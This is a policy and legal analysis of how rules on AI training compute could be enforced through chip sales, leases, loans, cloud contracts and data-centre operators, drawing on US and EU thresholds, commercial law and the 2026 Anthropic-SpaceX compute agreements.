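# Enforcing rules on AI training compute through control of chips and data centres

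## What is to be enforced, and where access to compute can be refused

Training a large AI model means doing an enormous number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them working together for weeks or months. Researchers call the total the model's training compute and count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations (a floating-point number is a computer's way of writing a number with a fractional part). More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, and a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts. For those two reasons, legislators in Europe and the United States have set thresholds of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties.

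A developer that ignores those duties can keep training until a regulator notices, opens a case and wins it. Chips allow more direct enforcement, because some of those who make, own, house or power them could stop a training run by withdrawing what they supply.

Governments already restrict AI chips, but mostly for reasons other than safety. US export controls are meant to keep advanced hardware from China and some other countries, and they don't limit what an American laboratory may train. Some of these controls might also help enforce a safety rule, but each would have to be judged separately. Checking a buyer's nationality, for example, doesn't show how large a model the buyer is training.

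### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

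The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it and monitor incidents. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also place a model in this class by decision. The criteria for such decisions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow officials to infer compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. In 2025 the Commission estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines on model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

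Three American states set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations", including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The penalty for each breach by these large developers is at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

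New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The caps in the earlier version were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same threshold and penalty caps, and from 2028 it also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only a few models exceed 10^26 operations so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

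None of these laws prohibits training above its threshold. A developer that uses ten times that much compute and meets every duty on time has done nothing illegal.

One clause in New York law comes close to requiring a licence. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mostly covers who owns the company and whom to contact there, and the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $145,000 over a 145-day training run. The training itself would cost at least $100 million, based on scaling up the Commission's estimate for a run a tenth of the size.

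Bills before the US Congress do include a power to stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers training above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down. Neither is law, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was still reworking it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

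The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less force than any of the statutes. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for four layers of oversight, listed in Business Standard's *US AI accord*: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies choose their own auditors and have not agreed on a single testing method. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord adds no regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as telling companies to police themselves. None of the four layers limits training compute or commits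 Nvidia to withhold chips from a signatory that fails its audit.

Refusing access to compute takes effect sooner than a fine. If a cloud provider closes a developer's account in the third week of a training run, the developer has a half-trained model and must find other chips, regardless of what a court decides a year later.

### How many chips, for how long

The hardware that a run needs follows from one multiplication:

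**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the most operations one chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a run achieves, and it stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's operations per second the car's speed.

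Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of them do 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, and the European figure of 10^25 in about two weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take 220,000 chips about 13 days and 2,000 chips about four years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

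These numbers assume arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the California and New York definitions count every operation alike, so a developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could reach the legal line in about half the time on the same chips. (The US export-control measure, total processing performance, corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.)

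Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, and different parties can limit different terms. Sellers, lessors and export licensing officers decide how many chips a developer gets, and the designer fixes their peak speed. Utilisation depends heavily on the links between chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, discuss exporting chips that can hold fast connections with only a few others, which would make them poor at large training runs but still useful for smaller jobs. No such chips existed when they wrote. Data-centre operators, cloud providers and electricity suppliers can cut a run short.

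A 13-day training run can start and finish between periodic reports. California and New York require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. In three months, 220,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP and most of a seventh. Controls that require developers to renew their access have the same problem. If renewal is quarterly, a refusal may well arrive after the run has finished, so a cluster of this size would need renewal every few days.

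The total also depends on which operations are counted. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer may do this work on separate clusters rented from different companies, in which case no single provider could tell from its own records that the customer had exceeded the threshold.

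### Why compute, and how good a proxy it is

Regulators could aim at data or algorithms instead. Heim and colleagues prefer compute because it has four properties that the alternatives lack, at least in combination:

- It is detectable. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, and a supplier can hand it over or keep it. Restricting access to an algorithm or a finished model is much harder.
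- It is quantifiable, in operations per second and in the bandwidth between chips.
- Its supply is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the making of fabrication equipment, and at some steps there is only one.

Detectability matters least for enforcement. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot see what it is computing. Heim and colleagues think that an operator could learn a fair amount about a customer's workload from figures it already has, such as the number of chips in use, the hours and the internet traffic. A model that serves users needs constant traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored on site. Their bolder claim, that nobody can acquire tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously, now looks more doubtful. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and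 a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. US agents investigated suspected smuggling for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist only in November 2026. If the allegations are true, a very visible buyer obscured where its chips ended up.

One doubt about thresholds is that training compute may not show how dangerous a model is. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a specialised model with dangerous abilities could fall far below any current legal threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. Another problem is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which algorithmic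 progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. This is a fair defence of a rule aimed at the frontier, but not of one meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, because that threshold would have to fall every year and would cover more and more developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using the number as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That seems right for a reporting duty, but this evidence is too weak to justify stopping a run based on the number alone.

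### The chain from designer to developer

Nvidia designs the H100 chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs), makes it, and a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds several into one machine. A buyer purchases the machine, often with borrowed money. It goes into a data centre, which another company may operate, and a cloud provider may rent it to the developer that trains the model. An electricity supplier powers the data centre.

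Each of these parties can refuse something. A seller can refuse only before delivery, but a party that supplies something the user needs repeatedly can still refuse later.

| Party | What it can refuse | How the refusal works |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The sale of the chip; later, software updates and support | Once at the sale; afterwards only as far as the user needs the updates |
| Foundry | Manufacture of further chips | Once, with no effect on chips already in use |
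| Server maker | Assembly and delivery; later, repairs and spare parts | Once, with a slow effect through repairs |
| Owner | Sale or lease of the machine | Once if it sells; continuing if it leases |
| Lender | The loan; after a default, continued use of chips that serve as security | Once at signing, and again if the borrower defaults |
| Operator | Space, power, cooling and network connection | Continuing |
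| Cloud provider | New accounts, further hours, renewals | Continuing |
| Electricity supplier | A grid connection; the supply itself | Once for the connection; continuing for the supply |

Refusal therefore mostly works only once at the most concentrated part of the chain. If TSMC stopped making AI chips tomorrow, a data centre that already had 20,000 H100s would keep training models, and the shortage would eventually reach every developer, whether or not it had broken a rule. Chip designers have somewhat more leverage than the foundry because customers come back for the next generation. Nvidia used this leverage in November 2026 when, as Lau and colleagues report, it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. A customer that doesn't plan to buy again has less reason to comply.

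Further down the supply chain, refusals are quicker and can be much more selective. A cloud provider can close one account without affecting its other customers. A colocation operator, which rents space to customers who bring their own chips, can cut the power to one customer's racks, though it knows far less than a cloud provider about what the chips are doing. An electricity supplier can usually only cut power to the whole site, including other tenants, and some sites generate their own power. A lender has less power in practice than on paper, because it has no grounds to act while the borrower pays on time and meets the loan's other terms.

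A developer that fills several places in the chain also depends on fewer companies that could refuse it compute. Google designs its own AI chips, owns and operates data centres, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models. The outside companies that could refuse it are mainly the foundry, whose refusal would come too late to affect a run in progress, and the electricity supplier, whose refusal would be a very blunt control. A rule that relied on cloud providers would therefore bind a start-up that rents its chips but not Google, one of the largest developers, unless the law also required companies to refuse compute to their own developers.

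The threshold laws place their duties on the developer, and none of them requires a cloud provider or an operator to cut off access. Governments have gone further down the supply chain for export control, and an interim US rule of 16 November 2026 addresses Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. For now, a party that wanted to refuse access after delivery to enforce a safety rule would have to rely on its own rights over the hardware or on its contracts. Rights over the hardware depend first on who holds title, or legal ownership. A company that sells its servers outright gives up title on delivery, while one that leases them keeps it for as long as the developer uses the chips.

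## Why a lease can bind the user of chips when a sale cannot

A company that sells chips can put almost any lawful condition into the contract, including a promise not to train a model above a certain size without permission. That promise binds the buyer, but if the buyer resells the chips, the next owner has made no such promise. Unlike a right of way over land, a restriction on the use of ordinary goods doesn't usually bind later owners. The seller can sue the first buyer, and may have a claim against a second buyer that knowingly induced the breach, but it can't take the chips back because it no longer owns them.

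Patent law used to offer US sellers a way round this. Lexmark, a printer maker, sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use each one once and return it only to Lexmark. A company called Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in 2017, holding that a patent holder that sells a product "exhausts all of its patent rights in that item" (quoted by Rantanen), whatever restrictions it attaches and wherever the sale takes place. The law firm Schwabe's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* adds that the seller may still sue its own customer for breach of contract. Nvidia could therefore sue a data-centre company that broke a promise about training, but it couldn't use its patents against a developer that bought the chips from that company.

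The Court reasoned that goods should not carry a "legal cloud on title" as they move through the market. It gave the example of a shop that restores and sells used cars, which could hardly do business if the maker of every part could sue. There is an exception for manufacturers that work under a licence. Midpage's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017) lists an older case in which the patent holder could sue because its licensee had knowingly sold goods outside the scope of the licence. That exception might help a designer that lets other companies make and sell its chips, but not one that sells them itself, as Nvidia does.

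Software gives a seller somewhat more control over how a chip is used, because the chip's owner usually has only a licence to the software that runs it. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for the drivers of its GeForce gaming chips has barred most use in data centres. A software licence for training chips could limit training in the same way, but an owner could keep using the version it already had while the two sides argued in court.

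### What the owner keeps under a lease

In a lease, the customer (the lessee) pays for the right to possess and use a machine for a fixed term, and the owner (the lessor) keeps title. Most of the American rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations. Article 2A covers leases of goods, and Article 9 covers loans secured by goods.

The official comment on section 2A-301, which the D.C. Council publishes with the District's version, uses an example about farm machinery to explain the owner's position. Company A leases six combine harvesters to B, and B subleases two of them to C. If B stops paying A, in most cases A can recover the two harvesters from C, even if C has paid B on time. C is left with a claim for damages against B. If A had sold the harvesters to B, A would have no claim on the two that C holds.

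An owner can also forbid the lessee to pass the goods on. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Alienability of party's interest under lease contract or of lessor's residual interest*, a transfer that breaks such a ban generally still takes effect, but it gives the owner remedies against the lessee. The owner can use these remedies only if it finds out about the transfer.

A lease may not bind a developer that subleases AI chips. Under the New York State Senate's *Sale or Sublease of Goods by Lessee* (2014), a sublessee generally takes the goods subject to the original lease. But if the lessee is a merchant that deals in goods of that kind, a customer who subleases from it in the ordinary course of business "takes free of the existing lease contract". If an owner leases servers to a neocloud (a cloud provider specialised in AI chips) that regularly leases whole machines to developers, a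 developer might therefore hold its servers free of the owner's condition on training. The owner could prevent this by making every sublessee sign an agreement with it directly. A developer that only uses the machines over the internet is probably not a sublessee, since it never takes possession of them.

### What happens after a breach

If a lessee trains without a permit when the lease forbids it, the owner can repossess the machines only if that kind of default allows repossession. Missed rent always does. For other defaults, the New York State Senate's *Lessor's Remedies* (2014) gives the owner whatever remedies the lease provides, and the full statutory set only if the default "substantially impairs the value of the lease contract". Training without a permit probably doesn't meet that test if the lessee still pays its rent on time. The lease therefore has to name unpermitted training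 as a default and give the owner the right to repossess the machines when it occurs.

If the lessee defaults, the owner can take the goods away or leave them in place and "render unusable any goods employed in trade or business", under section 2A-525 of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Lessor's Right to Possession of Goods*). Section 9-609 (New York State Senate, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*) gives a lender nearly the same right over equipment that secures its loan. According to the official comment on that section, published by the D.C. Council, disabling in place is meant for collateral such as heavy equipment, which may be impractical or too expensive to move. Racks of AI servers with their own power and cooling fit that description well.

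Neither the owner nor the lender needs a court order if it acts without a "breach of the peace", a phrase the Code leaves the courts to define. According to the comment, this condition applies to disabling as well as removal, a lender is responsible for contractors it hires, and it can't bring a police officer along without a court's authority. In disputes over cars, courts have often found a breach where the repossessor broke a lock or carried on over the debtor's objection. Data centres have guards and locked cages, so if the developer or the operator refuses entry, the owner will have to go to court unless it can disable the chips remotely.

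Leases can also delay enforcement. Article 2A gives a defaulting lessee no general right to a warning, but commercial leases usually do, and they often allow about 30 days to fix breaches other than missed rent. That is sensible for most breaches, but a 13-day training run on 220,000 H100s would finish in less than half that time. It is also unclear how a developer could fix the breach once the run is over, so the lease would have to specify in advance whether, for example, the developer must delete the model or keep it out of use until it has a permit.

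A lessee's bankruptcy can stop the owner from repossessing or disabling leased chips. When a US company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay bars creditors from seizing or exercising control over property of the bankrupt estate, which includes the company's right to use goods it leases. The company can keep using the goods while it decides whether to keep the lease, though it generally has to cure its defaults if it keeps it. Disabling the goods remotely doesn't avoid the problem. *Automating Repossession* (Moringiello) discusses how courts have applied the stay to lenders that disable cars this way. A special provision lets owners of leased aircraft recover a plane after 60 days unless the airline cures its defaults. Chip owners have no equivalent, even though chip financiers have copied much else from aircraft leasing.

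The stay does not generally prevent a government agency from using its regulatory powers, so a regulator's order to halt a training run would usually remain in force after a bankruptcy filing that stopped the chips' owner from halting it. Few solvent developers would file just to finish a run, but one that is already short of money and hopes its next model will rescue it might have other reasons to file.

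### Terms passed down a chain

Often the owner has no contract with the developer, because the owner leases the chips to a neocloud, which sells computing time to the developer. A flow-down clause deals with this by requiring the neocloud to impose the owner's terms on its customers, and to make them do the same with theirs. The US Defense Department uses such a clause for computer security. Its contractors must report breaches within 72 hours and must include the same duty in subcontracts that involve sensitive defence information.

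The weakness of flow-down clauses is privity, the rule that normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If the developer trains without a permit, it breaks its contract with the neocloud, and only the neocloud can sue on that contract. If the neocloud does nothing, the owner can act against the neocloud, but may end up repossessing machines that also serve other, innocent customers. Each extra company in the chain is another that must notice the breach and be willing to lose a good customer over it.

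A regulator has even less standing, because it is not a party to any of these contracts. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give it that right. An owner and a developer could name the regulator as a beneficiary, but neither has an obvious reason to do so.

Legislation can give the owner a reason to enforce the lease. A statute could forbid anyone to lease out more than a certain quantity of AI chips unless the lease contains the permit condition, a right for the owner to disable the chips, and a duty to use that right when the regulator asks. A government that licensed data centres could attach the same terms to the licence. The regulator could then act against the owner under the statute or withdraw the licence, without having to sue on the lease, and the owner would use the lease to act against the user.

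Export law already has some of this effect. *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises data-centre companies that lease out equipment to specify in the lease who will provide the information and commitments needed for export licences. It warns that US controls may apply to a chip throughout its life, including its use, storage and disposal. It also warns against relying on standard clauses and signed assurances, which did not outweigh other signs of a violation in recent enforcement cases. The same warning applies to a permit condition passed through four contracts if nobody checks what the machines are doing.

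### When IBM and United Shoe would only lease

IBM and another American manufacturer once controlled equipment across a whole industry by refusing to sell it. Until the 1950s IBM only leased its punched-card tabulating machines, so no second-hand market could develop, and IBM could withdraw a machine from a customer that broke the terms. Those terms required customers to use IBM's own cards, but the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 1936. IBM had argued that badly made cards would jam the machines, and the Court answered that IBM could require cards that met a specification, whoever made them.

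The government sued again in 1952, alleging that IBM owned more than 90% of the tabulating machines in the country. IBM settled in 1956 through a consent decree, which has the force of a court order. It agreed to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, with sale prices in reasonable proportion to the rent, and to supply parts to buyers.

United Shoe Machinery had gone further. It supplied at least three-quarters of the American market for shoemaking machinery, and it leased its most important machines, usually for ten years, and refused to sell them. The lease obliged a shoemaker to use a machine to full capacity on any work it could do, rather than give that work to a competitor's machine. A customer that returned a machine early paid extra charges. United's own mechanics did the repairs without a separate fee, so they were often in its customers' factories. In 1953 a federal court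 in Massachusetts found that the leases helped United to monopolise the market illegally. It ordered the company to offer for sale any machine it leased, to limit leases to five years, to drop the full-capacity clause and to charge for repairs separately. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the following year.

The histories of IBM and United show that a maker can dictate how thousands of customers use a machine for decades if it keeps title. US authorities would probably object, as they did then, if Nvidia stopped selling chips and only leased them, and an agreement among several chip designers to do so would look worse. A permit condition is easier to defend than IBM's card rule because it doesn't steer business towards the lessor, and it resembles the specification that the Court was prepared to accept in 1936. But the courts objected to United's whole leasing system, not only to single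 clauses, so a dominant designer would be much safer if a statute required it to lease than if it chose to.

Once IBM had to sell its computers, independent leasing companies bought them and rented them out more cheaply. Ownership moved from the manufacturer to financiers, as is now happening with AI chips.

### Who holds title to AI chips now

Much of the money for AI chips now goes through companies that exist only to own them. Lenders fund such a company, which buys the chips and leases them to a developer or pledges them as security for a loan. The arrangement keeps the debt partly separate from the developer's other obligations and gives the lenders a claim on the hardware.

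The largest documented example is the $63 billion financing that Blackstone and three banks announced in October 2026 for Broadcom chips and networking equipment. According to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026), a new company will buy the equipment and lease it to two Anthropic subsidiaries for five years, and Anthropic itself will guarantee the rent. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment is sold, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the proceeds and 72.5% of what is still owed on the lease. For example, if Anthropic owed $100 and the equipment sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50. Broadcom estimates that this liability could reach about $43 billion. It can also choose to take over the lease, so it may have a say in what happens to the hardware long after selling it.

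SpaceX raised about $44 billion in a similar way to obtain Nvidia chips. Saturn Funding Trust issues the debt and passes the proceeds to another company, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV*. The five-year lease is on "hell-or-high-water" terms. SpaceX must pay even if the chips break, become obsolete or fail to make a profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*.

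CoreWeave, a neocloud, pledges chips instead. For a loan of up to $8.5 billion in March 2026, it put the chips into a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, which is the borrower. The repayments depend on a contract to supply computing capacity to Meta, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). The CoreWeave group keeps title to the chips, and the lenders have a claim on them if the subsidiary defaults. UA.News reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 16% in early December 2026, which suggests that investors see a real risk of default.

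The Uniform Commercial Code treats a lease as a sale on credit, whatever the parties call it, if the lessee can't end it early and the term covers the whole economic life of the goods. CoreWeave writes off its equipment over six years, and newer chips can make it obsolete sooner, so a five-year lease comes close to covering its whole economic life. While money is owed, a lease and a secured loan differ little for enforcement, because lessor and lender can both disable the equipment after a default. But the lender's claim ends with the last payment, and so does any condition that depends on it.

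A permit condition in leases would affect some developers much more than others. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The condition would cover most of the hardware that Anthropic expects to use, but much less of Google's, since Google owns many of its chips outright. If it applied only to leases, any developer with enough cash would have a reason to buy instead.

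### One permit rule, three ways of getting chips

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a permit. A developer without a permit has 20,000 H100s, which would need about 145 days for such a run.

If the developer bought the chips from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can sue it for breaking any promise in the sales contract. If the developer bought them second-hand, it made no promise to the manufacturer, and nobody has a private right to stop the training run unless the chips are collateral for a loan. A lender whose loan agreement makes unpermitted training a default could disable the chips, at least until the developer repaid the loan.

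If the developer leases the chips, how soon the owner can act depends on how the lease defines a breach. A clause that repeats the rule is nearly useless, because the run does not exceed 10^26 FLOP until day 145, when the model is finished. California's test would apply sooner, because it depends on what the developer intends when it starts the run, but an owner can't easily prove what its customer intends. A lease with a lower threshold would work better. It could require the developer to show its permit before any single run passes 10^25 FLOP, which these chips would reach after about two weeks. If the owner gave notice then and allowed 30 days to comply, the period would end around day 45, with less than a third of the run complete. Even if it took another two months to get a court order, the run would stop a little over 70% of the way through.

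The same lease fails with 220,000 chips because the run passes 10^25 FLOP on the second day and 10^26 on the fourteenth, before the notice period ends. For a cluster of that size, the developer would have to show the permit before the owner switched the machines on for the run, and the lease could not give the developer time to cure a breach.

If the developer rents computing time from a cloud provider, the provider already has the machines. It can close the developer's account as soon as their contract allows, without repossessing anything or entering anyone else's building. If the provider leases its chips, their owner can use a flow-down clause to press it to act, but the owner's only direct remedy is to take machines back from the provider.

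### Whether an owner would use its rights

This assumes that the owner wants to enforce the condition, but its financial interest is in the rent. Anthropic puts the total rent on its Broadcom-related leases at $161.2 billion before interest, according to Observer. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $88 million a day. An owner that repossessed the chips would lose that income and have to find another customer, which may be hard for custom hardware. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* cites Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, who considers Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. The companies that hold title also tend to have no staff of their own, and would probably need their lenders' consent to give up a paying customer.

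Lenders care how chips are used when the use threatens their money. SpaceX plans to build data centres in orbit, and its lenders sought a clause to stop it from launching the chips that secured their debt, because chips on a satellite would be very hard to repossess. El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* reports that it is unclear whether the clause reached the final documents. The reporting doesn't suggest that the lenders asked for any limit on what SpaceX trains. They have less financial reason to, since an unpermitted training run doesn't damage the chips and may make the tenant richer.

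The law could change that calculation by making owners liable, but a modest fine would not be enough. California's maximum penalty for a developer's breach, $1 million, equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's rent on those leases. Congress has also tended to protect passive owners, and chip lessors would certainly ask for the same protection. Federal law shields aircraft lessors from liability for accidents that happen while someone else controls the plane, and since 2005 it has given car-rental companies similar protection.

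The threat of losing the chips themselves would be harder to ignore. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld Puerto Rico's seizure of a leased yacht after police found marijuana on it. The leasing company knew nothing about the drugs and learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent. The Court reasoned that the risk of forfeiture might make owners more careful about whom they lease to. Congress later softened the rule for most federal forfeitures by protecting owners who did not know of the offence, or who did all that could reasonably be expected to stop it once they knew.

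A similar rule for chips would work well for enforcement. An owner would lose nothing if its customer deceived it, but once a regulator had notified it of an unpermitted run, it would have to act or risk losing equipment worth billions. If the lease had hell-or-high-water terms, acting might not even lose the owner rent, because it could suspend the chips without ending the lease and the customer would probably still have to pay. Lenders would then have the same reason to restrict unpermitted training that SpaceX's lenders had for keeping their chips on Earth, and they would insist on a right to stop the chips before agreeing to lend.

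## What the compute contracts of AI developers provide

Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares to the public in 2026, and US securities law required each to describe its main commitments in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both prospectuses describe the agreements under which Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Outsiders therefore know more about these agreements than about most compute contracts, although they can't read the agreements themselves. The terms known so far mainly concern price, delivery and the right to end the agreements.

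### The agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work). SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its first public prospectus, in a passage reproduced on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, for capacity in Colossus 1 and the larger Colossus II. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

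Musk then gave a shorter term, writing on X that the deal was "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that he also said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, either party could give notice after an initial three months. Adding the 90 days' notice makes a minimum of about 180 days, which matches Musk's figure if he was including the notice period. His word "thereafter" implies a minimum of about 270 days, but the prospectus is better evidence because investors can sue over errors in it.

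The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest exit. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October:

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither party leaves early | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
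| Earliest notice | After three months, in August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | About April 2027 for one, and between late May and late June for the other |

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November without changing these terms, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

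Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can give notice for any reason. It could withdraw its chips over a safety dispute without having to prove anything, or to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could end the deal and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the arrangement works both ways, since SpaceX's income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. Both remarks appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Because SpaceX need not give a reason, a regulator couldn't easily tell whether it had ended the deal over safety or money.

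Anthropic's other large providers have less freedom to end their contracts. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one party commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it doesn't use, according to the same report. If Anthropic started a training run without a required permit, these providers could generally end their contracts over it only if the run counted as a serious breach.

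### Musk's post about harm to humanity

Some press reports describe a further right for SpaceX to take its chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed people. These reports trace back to a post Musk made on X around the time of the May announcement. He wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that take "the right steps" to make sure their AI is good for humanity, and that it would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes the post in full.

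News articles began to call Musk's claim a "clause", but the two cited here add no evidence beyond his words. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, discussed his post under the heading "The kill-switch clause", but noted that the clause wasn't in the press release and might not be in the contract. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) then wrote that the contract "allegedly includes" a "Humanity Clause".

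No such right appears in the passages about the agreements that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two prospectuses. The agreements themselves might contain one, but SpaceX hasn't filed them. When the SEC's staff asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that it didn't have to file them because its business didn't substantially depend on them. It argued that either party could leave on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

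If that is true, SpaceX would lose less by withdrawing its chips than the owner of Anthropic's custom Broadcom hardware would. But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic when it wrote to the SEC. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

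Musk's post can't have created the right on its own. SpaceX signed the agreements on 3 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, and one party can't add a term to a signed contract by announcing it. Musk may have meant the 90-day exit, which would let SpaceX take the chips back for any reason.

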